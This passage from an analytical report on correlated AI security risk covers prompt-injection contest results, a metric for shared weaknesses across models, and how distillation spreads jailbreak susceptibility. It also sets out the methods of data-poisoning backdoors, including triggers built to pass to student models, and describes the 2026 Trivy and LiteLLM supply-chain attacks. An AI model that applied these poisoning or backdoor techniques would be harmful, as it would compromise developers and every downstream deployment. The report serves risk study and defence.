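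The 8,648 successes represent fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, and the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the contributions. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how misleading such counts can be. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11. The researchers attribute the gap partly to tools that kept rewording a few tricks. A better measure of shared weakness would be the smallest number of attacks needed to break every model in a group.

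Some of the organisers had a stake in the results. Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder Zico Kolter, a senior author of the 2026 paper, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the second contest and advised on its design. Entrants saw only random aliases for the models, which made it hard for them to favour one developer but did not affect the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American institutes the full data.

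### Why 0.5% cannot be multiplied by the number of deployments

The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 in the contest is an average over thousands of different attacks, most of which failed. An attacker doesn't have to use an average attack, so the rate doesn't predict that an attack on 1,000 deployments of the model would compromise five of them.

Suppose 99 of every 100 attacks never work on a certain model and the remaining one works half the time. The average success rate is then 0.5%. If 1,000 deployments each receive a different attack, chosen at random, about five will be compromised. If they all receive the same randomly chosen attack, usually none will be compromised, but one time in 100, about 500 will be. An attacker who first tests attacks in private needs about 200 tests, on average, to find one that works. Sending that attack to all 1,000 deployments would compromise about 500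 of them.

The same example gives a value for ρ, the correlation between deployments. If q is the success rate of an individual attack and p is the average of q over all attacks, two deployments that receive the same attack have the correlation

ρ = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)]

With p at 0.005 and Var(q) at about 0.0025, ρ is about 0.5. If every attack had the same 0.5% chance of success, Var(q) and ρ would both be zero, and five would be a reasonable forecast. This ρ applies only to deployments that receive the same attack, so it is not the correlation between yearly losses.

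The example is invented, but the contest supports the main assumption. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again, a rate about a hundred times the 0.5% average for Opus 4.5. Anthropic makes the same point in its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the second half of 2026, where it writes that sending a working malicious email to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it". The reruns suggest that "every" is too strong, since a proven attack often failed on its second try even in an identical conversation. Real mailboxes would differ more, and someone might report the attack before the last email arrived.

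Repeated attempts on a single target are not independent either. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted figures in July showing that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Some scenarios are much harder than others, and further attempts on a hard one add little. Assuming independence can therefore overestimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying one target, even though it underestimates the danger from an attacker who reuses a successful attack.

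A success rate also omits the most important number for a forecast, which is how many attacks people actually send. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter when agents read thousands of outside texts a day. How much they matter depends on how many of those texts are attacks, which the contest could not measure.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models do better on Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on it, at 2.0% when attackers had 15 attempts, while the best model from another developer was at 16.5%. The Fable 5.1 safety report uses a later version with 37 scenarios, nine more than before, and 1,804 attacks, 670 more than before, which Gray Swan chose because they transferred well. On this version, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% and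 Opus 5 scored 4.8%. Because the benchmark and the test setup had both changed, the rise from 2.0% to 4.8% does not mean that Opus 5 had become weaker.

Changing the attacker can make an even larger difference. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on the contest data. Anthropic reports that one version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. A stronger version, after longer training on the same 40 scenarios, succeeded in 90.93%. Adding a detector for planted instructions reduced the stronger version's success rate to 18.21%. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real attacks because a real attacker cannot usually practise on the exact target.

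*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, advises caution when comparing results between developers because Shade was trained against Claude models. Anthropic notes a similar problem with the benchmark. Models included in the contests tend to score worse because entrants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not included.

In the Fable 5.1 tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests. When a filter suspects a dangerous cybersecurity request, Anthropic's system passes it from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 gave the answer in every successful attempt. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A customer who upgrades can therefore still be exposed to the older model's weaknesses, and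 counting the model names on the market would overstate how diverse the deployments are.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 of its contests since September 2024. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker's summary doesn't specify the kind of attack, so these rates cannot be compared directly with those of the earlier contests.

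The tracker's prompt injection results from early December are easier to interpret. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, with up to 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to iAfrica, open-weight models, which users can download, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A successful attack on an open-weight model may also remain useful for longer, because the developer can't fix every downloaded copy.

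## Weaknesses passed on through shared training data and shared teacher models

The contests showed that attacks often work on more than one model, but they could not show why models from different companies share weaknesses. The models may have learned them from the same material. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and many also use distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation gives a small model some of a large model's skills at low cost. If it also passes on the large model's weaknesses, a hospital and a bank that chose different suppliers may still be open to the same attack.

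### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October 2026 by Leo Elmecker-Plakolm and three colleagues, proposes a way to measure this. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group:

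SAR = (1/M) × min{ |V| : V ⊆ T, and V breaks at least (1 − δ)M models }

M is the number of models. T contains every attack the test allows on a given request, for example every way of adding up to 30 tokens to it. V is a selection of attacks from T, and |V| is the number of attacks in it. A model counts as broken if at least one attack in V makes it answer harmfully. δ (delta) is the share of models that the attacker may leave unbroken, so δ = 0 means the attacker must break every model. If no selection breaks enough models, SAR is 1 by definition.

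Suppose two groups each contain six models, and every model is vulnerable to at least one attack. In the first group, attack A breaks models 1, 2 and 3, and attack B breaks models 4, 5 and 6. In the second group, each attack breaks only one model. Testing the models one at a time would give the same result for both groups, since an attacker can break all twelve. But an attacker needs only two attacks to break the whole first group, for a SAR of 2/6 or about 0.33, and six to break the second, for a SAR of 1. Breaking half the models takes one attack in the first group and three in the second.

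Finding the smallest number is a version of the set-cover problem in computer science, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the models, and each attack is the set of models it breaks. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The researchers also can't list the sets in advance, because they learn which models an attack breaks only after finding the attack and trying it. They therefore use a greedy search:

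1. Look for a single attack that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Record the attack and remove the models it broke.
3. Repeat until enough models have fallen.

A greedy search can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose the first group is also vulnerable to attack C, which breaks models 2, 3, 4 and 5. The search picks C first because it breaks four models, and then still needs A for model 1 and B for model 6, which makes three attacks instead of two. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste. If k* is the true minimum and k̂ is the number the search returns, then

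k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*

where τ (tau) is the number of models that must fall and α (alpha) is the guaranteed quality of each search step, with 1 meaning that it always finds the best attack. For six models and a perfect search, the estimate is at most about 2.8 times the true value. Real searches are not perfect and nobody knows their α, so the estimate is an upper bound at an unknown distance from the truth. It can fall because the models have come to share more weaknesses, or because the search happens to work better on them.

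### What happened after training on DeepSeek and Claude outputs

The researchers first tried the measure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A group of 20 networks with several designs was much harder to break with a few attacks than groups of 20 with a single design. They then trained the 20 mixed networks on 240,000 more images labelled by a single teacher model. Breaking 85% of the group then took substantially fewer attacks, although each network on its own was about as easy to attack as before.

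For language models, the attacks were strings of text added to harmful requests, and a separate model judged the answers. One group had six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The other had eight models from five developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on outputs of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then with versions trained further on outputs of Anthropic's Claude. The table gives the average number of attacks needed per request, which is SAR multiplied by the number of models in the group.

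| | Six models: all | Six models: half | Eight models: all | Eight models: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 1.22 | 5.408 | 2.04 |
| After R1 outputs | 3.072 | 1.21 | 4.072 | 1.49 |
| After R1, then Claude outputs | 1.728 | 1.01 | 3.824 | 1.40 |

Both groups became easier to break. The six models' resistance fell mostly during training on the Claude outputs, and the eight models' resistance fell mostly during training on the R1 outputs, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Because the Claude outputs always came second, the comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of longer training.

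The six original models already had much in common. On average, only about 1.2 attacks were needed to break half of them, perhaps because five of the six belong to one family.

### Whether the shared teacher was the cause

These numbers would also have fallen if the training had merely made each model weaker, partly because of how the scoring works. A model that gives a harmful answer to the plain request counts as broken without any attack, and if at least one model resists every attack, the group gets the maximum score. Suppose one model in a group of eight resists every attack on half of the requests, so those requests score 8, while three attacks are enough to break the whole group on the rest. The mean is 5.5. If training weakens that one model so that three attacks are always enough, the mean drops to 3, even if the other seven models share no more weaknesses than before.

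The results for half of each group are less open to this objection, because one model that is hard to break can't prevent half of the group from being broken. By that measure, the eight models still became 27% easier to break after the R1 outputs, but the six models became less than 1% easier to break.

The researchers also trained another group of ten small models on R1's outputs and tracked both measures. Individual robustness, the share of attacks that fail, fell by 5.3%, while SAR fell by 15.0%. They interpret the difference as a sign that the group's shared risk grew faster than its members' individual weakness. They may be right, but SAR in this test required an attack to succeed against 85% of the group, or nine of the ten models. It therefore depends heavily on the most robust models. If those weakened a little, SAR could fall by more than average individual robustness even if the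 models' weaknesses were unrelated.

There is good evidence that distillation can weaken individual models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, including several that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. One type of attack succeeded on 7.9% of harmful requests against the original Llama 3.1 70B and 58.6% against its distilled version. Two of the Qwen models resisted the same type of attack better after distillation, but Li and colleagues found that safety generally got worse.

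Distillation may make a model less safe regardless of the teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes a case in which distillation meant to help models resist jailbreaks made them less safe. It attributes this mainly to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before, and cites earlier findings that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

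According to the appendix of *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, the original models in the six-model group were base models without safety training. Base models continue a text and often don't answer questions, so some may have "resisted" harmful requests only because they were bad at following any request before training on R1's outputs taught them to answer.

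A fair test of the shared-teacher explanation would compare three copies of the same group of models after equal amounts of training. In the first copy, every model would learn from the same teacher. In the second, each would learn from a different teacher, and in the third, all would learn from text written by people. If only the first copy became easier to break with a few attacks, the shared teacher would be the likely cause. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes such a control. The digit experiment lacks one too, because all 20 networks received the same new images as well as the same teacher's labels.

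Other features of the study limit how a regulator could use its numbers. The groups of six, eight and ten models were small, and choosing different models might have changed the result. The main attack also needed full access to all the models at once to optimise one text against the whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the trend also appeared when the attacker saw only the models' replies, but their eight-model comparison for that attack used 25 requests before distillation and 22 after it, and they selected the two sets separately.

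The paper is also inconsistent about what it tested. The Claude teacher is Opus 4.6 in the abstract and results but Opus 4.5 in the introduction and appendix. The appendix describes the reasoning texts as "attributed to" Claude, which leaves some doubt about where they came from. One appendix table lists 25 harmful requests for the main attack, and another lists 100 from a different collection. These discrepancies would make the experiment hard to repeat exactly, but they don't explain why the numbers fell.

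### A better test of the mechanism

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of weakened targets. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to it in each model, and checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. When two models were very similar, a prompt that worked strongly on one was always likely to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks.

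Three experiments then made models more alike on purpose by training a student from one family on the answers of a teacher from another, such as a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers. The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the student's safeguards in place, the training data also included 5,120 of its own refusals. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that strongly broke the student after training worked better on the teacher than those that had strongly broken the student before training.

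Since the teacher had not changed, the student must have become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses, even though it had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. This supports the suggestion in the *International AI Safety Report* that models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. It also makes the assumption of full access less unrealistic, because an attacker could collect harmless answers from a model they can only rent, train an open model on them, and develop attacks on that copy.

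Angell and colleagues compared each student with the same model before distillation, not with a student of another teacher, so part of the gain might come from instruction training in general. They also measured transfer from student to teacher, whereas a monoculture of students would depend on transfer between students. Two students that move closer to the same teacher probably also move closer to each other, but Angell and colleagues did not test this. Distillation within one model family hardly changed the similarity, possibly because those models were already so alike.

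### The 250-document experiment

The weaknesses described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also plant one in text that many developers collect. Every developer who trained on a shared collection of that text would receive the same planted documents, so the attacker would not have to reach each developer separately.

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. That would make large models safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is still a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size normally received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule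 for using computing power efficiently, and some of the smaller models received half or double that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, and was intended to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers gave the trained models 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of their outputs, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 indicates an obvious breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents.

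The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes. One plausible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned data.

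Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. For the Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

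The near-constant number of poisoned documents matters more to the argument about systemic risk than the particular figure of 250, because it suggests that an attacker would not need to know who will use a public collection or how large their models will be. But the experiment did not test one poisoned collection against the filters of several developers, some of whom might have removed the documents.

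Anthropic notes that getting text into the training data is harder for attackers than writing 250 documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Getting text in may still not be very hard. The study cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection.

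Gibberish is also a mild harm and easy to notice. An attacker could put the trigger on a popular website and disable every affected assistant that reads it. This would be a nuisance for a thousand firms at once, but it would not expose their private mail. It is still unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to poison models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or to teach more complicated behaviour.

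The study also did not test whether its backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in. It was still possible that ordinary product development would remove most planted behaviour without anyone trying.

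### Whether planted behaviour survives further training

A year later, Hu and colleagues tracked their more harmful backdoor through a complete training process. This backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's program when a file path contains a company's name. Only the web text used in the first stage contained the poison. The three later stages used clean data to train the model on example answers, then on which of two answers people prefer, and then on computer tasks with automatic scoring.

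The clean training stages did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the trigger worked within 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low immediately after the poisoned stage because the model had not yet learned the format agents use to issue commands. A developer who tested a downloaded base model at that point could therefore miss a backdoor that their own clean training would later activate.

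The final rate depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. It was 3.2% for documents that imitated conversations with an agent and 92.7% for ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean examples easily overwrite a learned way of responding but do not correct a false belief. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out, because they look like normal technical writing.

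Hu and colleagues' main poisoning attack needed about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 used in the gibberish attack. With 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols, the largest model issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. With all 500,000 documents, the same weaker trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts in one run, although the average over three runs was 10.5%. So 250 documents should not be quoted as the number needed to take over an AI agent.

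Because success rose with model size, Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. Their training process also lacked a middle stage of training on high-quality data, which many developers now use.

Every deployment of the model would carry a backdoor of this type, but only those that handled the named company's files would trigger it. The attacker could change the program that the backdoor fetches at any time without touching the model. But all the copies would fetch it from the same address, so once somebody noticed, blocking that address would disarm them all. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling an agent's actions, for example by running it in isolation or asking a person to confirm risky commands, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

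### Whether students inherit a backdoor

A poisoned model might also pass its backdoor on to models that other developers train from it. Ordinary backdoors mostly do not spread this way. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, trained clean student models on six teachers with backdoors from earlier research, each of which gave harmful answers when its trigger appeared. The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of harmful requests in the teachers but on less than 6% in the students. Attackers choose rare triggers to avoid discovery, so the triggers hardly ever appeared in the training prompts and the students had little chance to learn the backdoor.

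De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger that students could learn. It combines several words that are common separately but seldom occur together, so the teacher behaves normally. But each word on its own slightly raises the probability of the harmful behaviour, and the student picks up this pattern. The new trigger worked on up to about 60% of requests in students, compared with a background rate of roughly 10% to 20% in students of clean teachers. The attacker had to guess what kind of prompts the student's developer would use, but often not the exact collection.

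In these experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. A student can learn from all of these probabilities or only from the finished text, and the choice turned out to be decisive. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers that refused any prompt containing a trigger. The table shows how often each student refused prompts with the trigger after learning from the teacher's responses to everyday instructions.

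| Student | Learned from text | Learned from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused in 99% to 100% of cases, and the students had refused in at most 1.5% before training. These results are for the trigger that spread best, which followed De Muri and colleagues' design. The backdoor was harmless, and each student belonged to the same model family as its teacher.

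Other properties did pass through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained some teacher models on questions from a difficult science test, then trained students on those teachers' answers to unrelated instructions. The students' average score on a related set of questions rose from 26.25% to 31.06%. For one student, the researchers also ran a control with an unaltered teacher, which the SAR experiments lack. That student scored 26.26% both before training and after learning from the unaltered teacher, but 31.31% after learning from the one trained on the test questions. When the training text consisted only of number sequences, the difference between the two teachers' students shrank to 1.5 percentage points, or three questions on a 198-question test.

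Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the teacher's output each property affects. Knowledge of a subject slightly changes the teacher's choice of words nearly everywhere, so a student can absorb it from almost any text. A backdoor affects the output only when its trigger appears. If this is right, a general susceptibility to certain tricks could pass from a hosted teacher such as Claude to its students through plain text, while a hidden trigger probably would not.

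Some broad traits can pass from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the original demonstration, a teacher model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer cats. A filter for suspicious words would find nothing to remove. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, which would tend to confine it to one model family. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular, low-compute training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

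Inherited backdoors are therefore mainly a concern with teachers that developers can download. Anyone who runs a model can read its full probabilities, while a company that rents out a model can choose to return only text. Nobody can repair downloadable models centrally, either. Even if the publisher withdrew a poisoned teacher, its students would keep what they had learned, and a firm that bought a product built on one of them might have no record of the teacher.

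## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises of 2026

The contests and training experiments dealt with weaknesses in models, but in March 2026 criminals reached many organisations through other software, without having to fool any model. The group, known as TeamPCP, put code that steals passwords and keys into Trivy, a security scanner, and five days later into LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. In October an unidentified attacker compromised LiteLLM again.

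### Why both tools sit close to valuable keys

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it in a build pipeline, the automated process that tests, packages and publishes new code. The pipeline needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to publish code or reach the firm's cloud accounts. Trivy may not need these credentials, but it can often read them because it runs in the same environment. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs, who thinks TeamPCP deliberately chose tools that run in environments containing credentials.

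LiteLLM, a library from the company BerriAI, lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so a developer can switch models without rewriting the program. Firms also run it as a gateway, a server that all their AI requests pass through. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, the gateway stores the firm's keys for every AI provider it uses, controls which employees may use which model, and tracks the cost. LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month.

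A firm that uses several models to avoid depending on one may therefore keep the keys to all of them in one place. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* still recommends a gateway to protect against a provider's outage, but points out that the gateway can itself be the source of a breach.

### How each theft supplied the means for the next

The chain began with an incomplete repair. Aqua Security disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took a few days, and Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. Aqua confirmed that the incomplete repair led to the next attack,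 but offered this route only as a possibility.

On 19 March TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a poisoned version of Trivy. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Boost Security Labs, 2026) reports that the group also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on a companion tool that runs Trivy on GitHub, where many developers keep their code. A developer who had chosen a version months earlier and changed nothing since could receive malicious code under the old label. On 23 March the group compromised plug-ins and automated tasks from Checkmarx, another security company.

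LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a routine check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three features of that pipeline. It did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it fetched the compromised one. All its steps shared one environment. That environment also contained long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, which the scan did not need.

On 24 March the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which programmers download Python packages. LiteLLM's public source code contained nothing malicious, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The two versions collected credentials from the computers that ran them, including keys to cloud accounts and databases, which could give the attackers access to other organisations.

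The compromise spread from firm to firm, and a shared component helped it at each step. How far such an incident spreads depends on which firms it reaches. A dental practice's stolen cloud key exposes that practice and its patients, whereas LiteLLM's stolen publishing key gave access to the computers of everyone who installed the next version. The average number of further victims per compromised firm determines whether an incident grows, but it does not show this difference between firms. A few suppliers account for most of the danger, so protecting their publishing keys would reduce it more than spreading the same effort evenly over all users.

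TeamPCP also seems to have automated part of the process. Help Net Security reports that the group probably released a worm on npm, the main public library for JavaScript packages, to spread a backdoor from one package to others.

### How long the malicious versions were available

A mistake by the attackers helped to expose the attack. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, noticed that his computer had run out of memory soon after Python started, and he traced the problem to the new LiteLLM package. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a bug made the malicious code keep starting copies of itself, and news of McMahon's discovery spread within the hour. Without the bug, the package might have stayed up for much longer.

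Accounts of how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were available range from 40 minutes to three hours or more. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages went live at 10:39 UTC and stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts the quarantine at about 11:25, 46 minutes after release. The programmer Simon Willison, writing the same day, estimated "just a few hours", and Rogerio's *A Note on the LiteLLM Vulnerability* (2026) says "several hours".

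The shorter figure is better supported because it has a start and end time. Part of the confusion may come from treating quarantine and deletion as one event. Quarantine stopped new downloads at about 11:25, but Dholakia and Jaff say that they and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

The longer window still matters to users. LiteLLM told users to check their systems if they had installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 without a fixed version. Many companies keep their own copies of public packages, and PyPI cannot recall those. Quarantine, a form of central repair, doesn't clean a computer that already has the package or cancel a key that the attackers hold.

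### Why fixed versions protected some users

People who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, escaped the attack in March. LiteLLM builds the image from a list that fixes the version of each dependency, and the image did not use the compromised PyPI packages. A pipeline that installed LiteLLM without naming a version would have received the newest release, which was malicious for those 46 minutes.

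Rogerio reports the same protection at LangWatch, whose software used lists of fixed versions throughout. No LangWatch customer was affected. Such lists matter most for software that a firm doesn't know it has. LiteLLM warned that other AI tools, including agent frameworks, could install it as a dependency. A firm with an inventory of the software components in its systems could have found out sooner whether it was exposed.

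A version number alone is weak protection if an attacker can change what it refers to, as happened with Trivy's labels. A safer method is to record a cryptographic hash, a long number calculated from the exact contents of the file. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to use hashes for the tools in their pipeline and to wait before adopting any new version.

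Delaying updates also carries risk, because new versions contain security fixes. In March, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later release once the company had verified it. In April, it published a warning about an SQL injection flaw (catalogued as CVE-2026-42208) in the part of the gateway that checks users' keys. The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a firm that stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from the March malware but vulnerable to SQL injection.

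Waiting to install a fix may be getting more dangerous. LiteLLM warned in October that AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack before users have upgraded. In November it opened a private registry that gives organisations the most serious fixes before the public. It therefore makes sense to delay routine updates by some days but install urgent fixes at once, which requires somebody at the firm who can tell the two apart. A waiting period also works partly because other people install new releases sooner and can discover malicious ones, as McMahon did by running the package.

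### Confirmed harm at the European Commission and Mercor

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, traced a breach of the European Commission's cloud account to a key that the attackers had stolen through Trivy. Some of the stolen data belonged to other EU bodies whose websites the Commission hosts. No AI product played a part in this breach.

Mercor, an American start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. The compromise of an AI library thus harmed a downstream company whose customers include AI developers. A breach at such a supplier could expose several competing developers at once, even if they share no models or code.

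These two cases are more informative than the many estimates of possible victims, because an official investigator examined one and the victim acknowledged the other. They are probably not the only harm. In March, Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, expected more breaches and extortion attempts to come to light and spoke of stolen credentials from "likely thousands" of environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). Some victims may never learn how an intruder got their password, and others may not report a breach unless the law requires it.

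### What the large numbers count

According to early claims, the attackers stole 500,000 credentials. Even if that figure is right, it is a poor measure of how many organisations they stole from, because a single pipeline can hold dozens of keys and the same key can appear in the data every time the pipeline runs. Some keys will also have expired or given access to nothing of value.

In August the security company CloudSEK published a different estimate of about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines. That is about 170 pipelines per organisation, so quoting the larger number as a count of victims greatly exaggerates how many there were. The smaller number isn't a count of victims either, because CloudSEK had reconstructed who was exposed. Despite its headline, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) explains this and adds that the figures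 need independent verification.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. This total agrees with CloudSEK's, but the agreement adds little evidence if both companies worked from the same stolen data. A domain can also appear in such an archive even if its owner was not breached. For example, one firm's pipeline may hold a password for another firm's service, and any pipeline that uses Amazon's cloud is likely to mention an Amazon address.

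Neither reported total shows which tool exposed each organisation. TeamPCP poisoned Trivy first, the Checkmarx tools four days later and LiteLLM the day after that, and the malicious code in all three stole credentials. If the data came from the whole campaign, some organisations may never have installed LiteLLM and instead lost their keys through Trivy, a scanner that firms use whether or not they have AI products.

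The totals also do not account for severity. A stolen LiteLLM gateway key might matter more to a firm than anything its scanner could reach.

SC Media's headline names only LiteLLM, but the attackers reached it through Trivy. The omission matters for policy because a rule covering only AI suppliers would have applied to LiteLLM but not to Trivy, the scanner that exposed it.

### The second compromise of LiteLLM

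On 21 October 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM had made its release process considerably safer since March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade-press article, releases went through a private code repository and used short-lived publishing credentials, the company signed its container images, and only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office could publish.

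These measures responded to the March attack, in which attackers had stolen a publishing key and uploaded packages directly. In October, the attacker instead took control of LiteLLM's pipeline, which LiteLLM acknowledges "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes at length from the company's 23 October analysis, which gives the following sequence.

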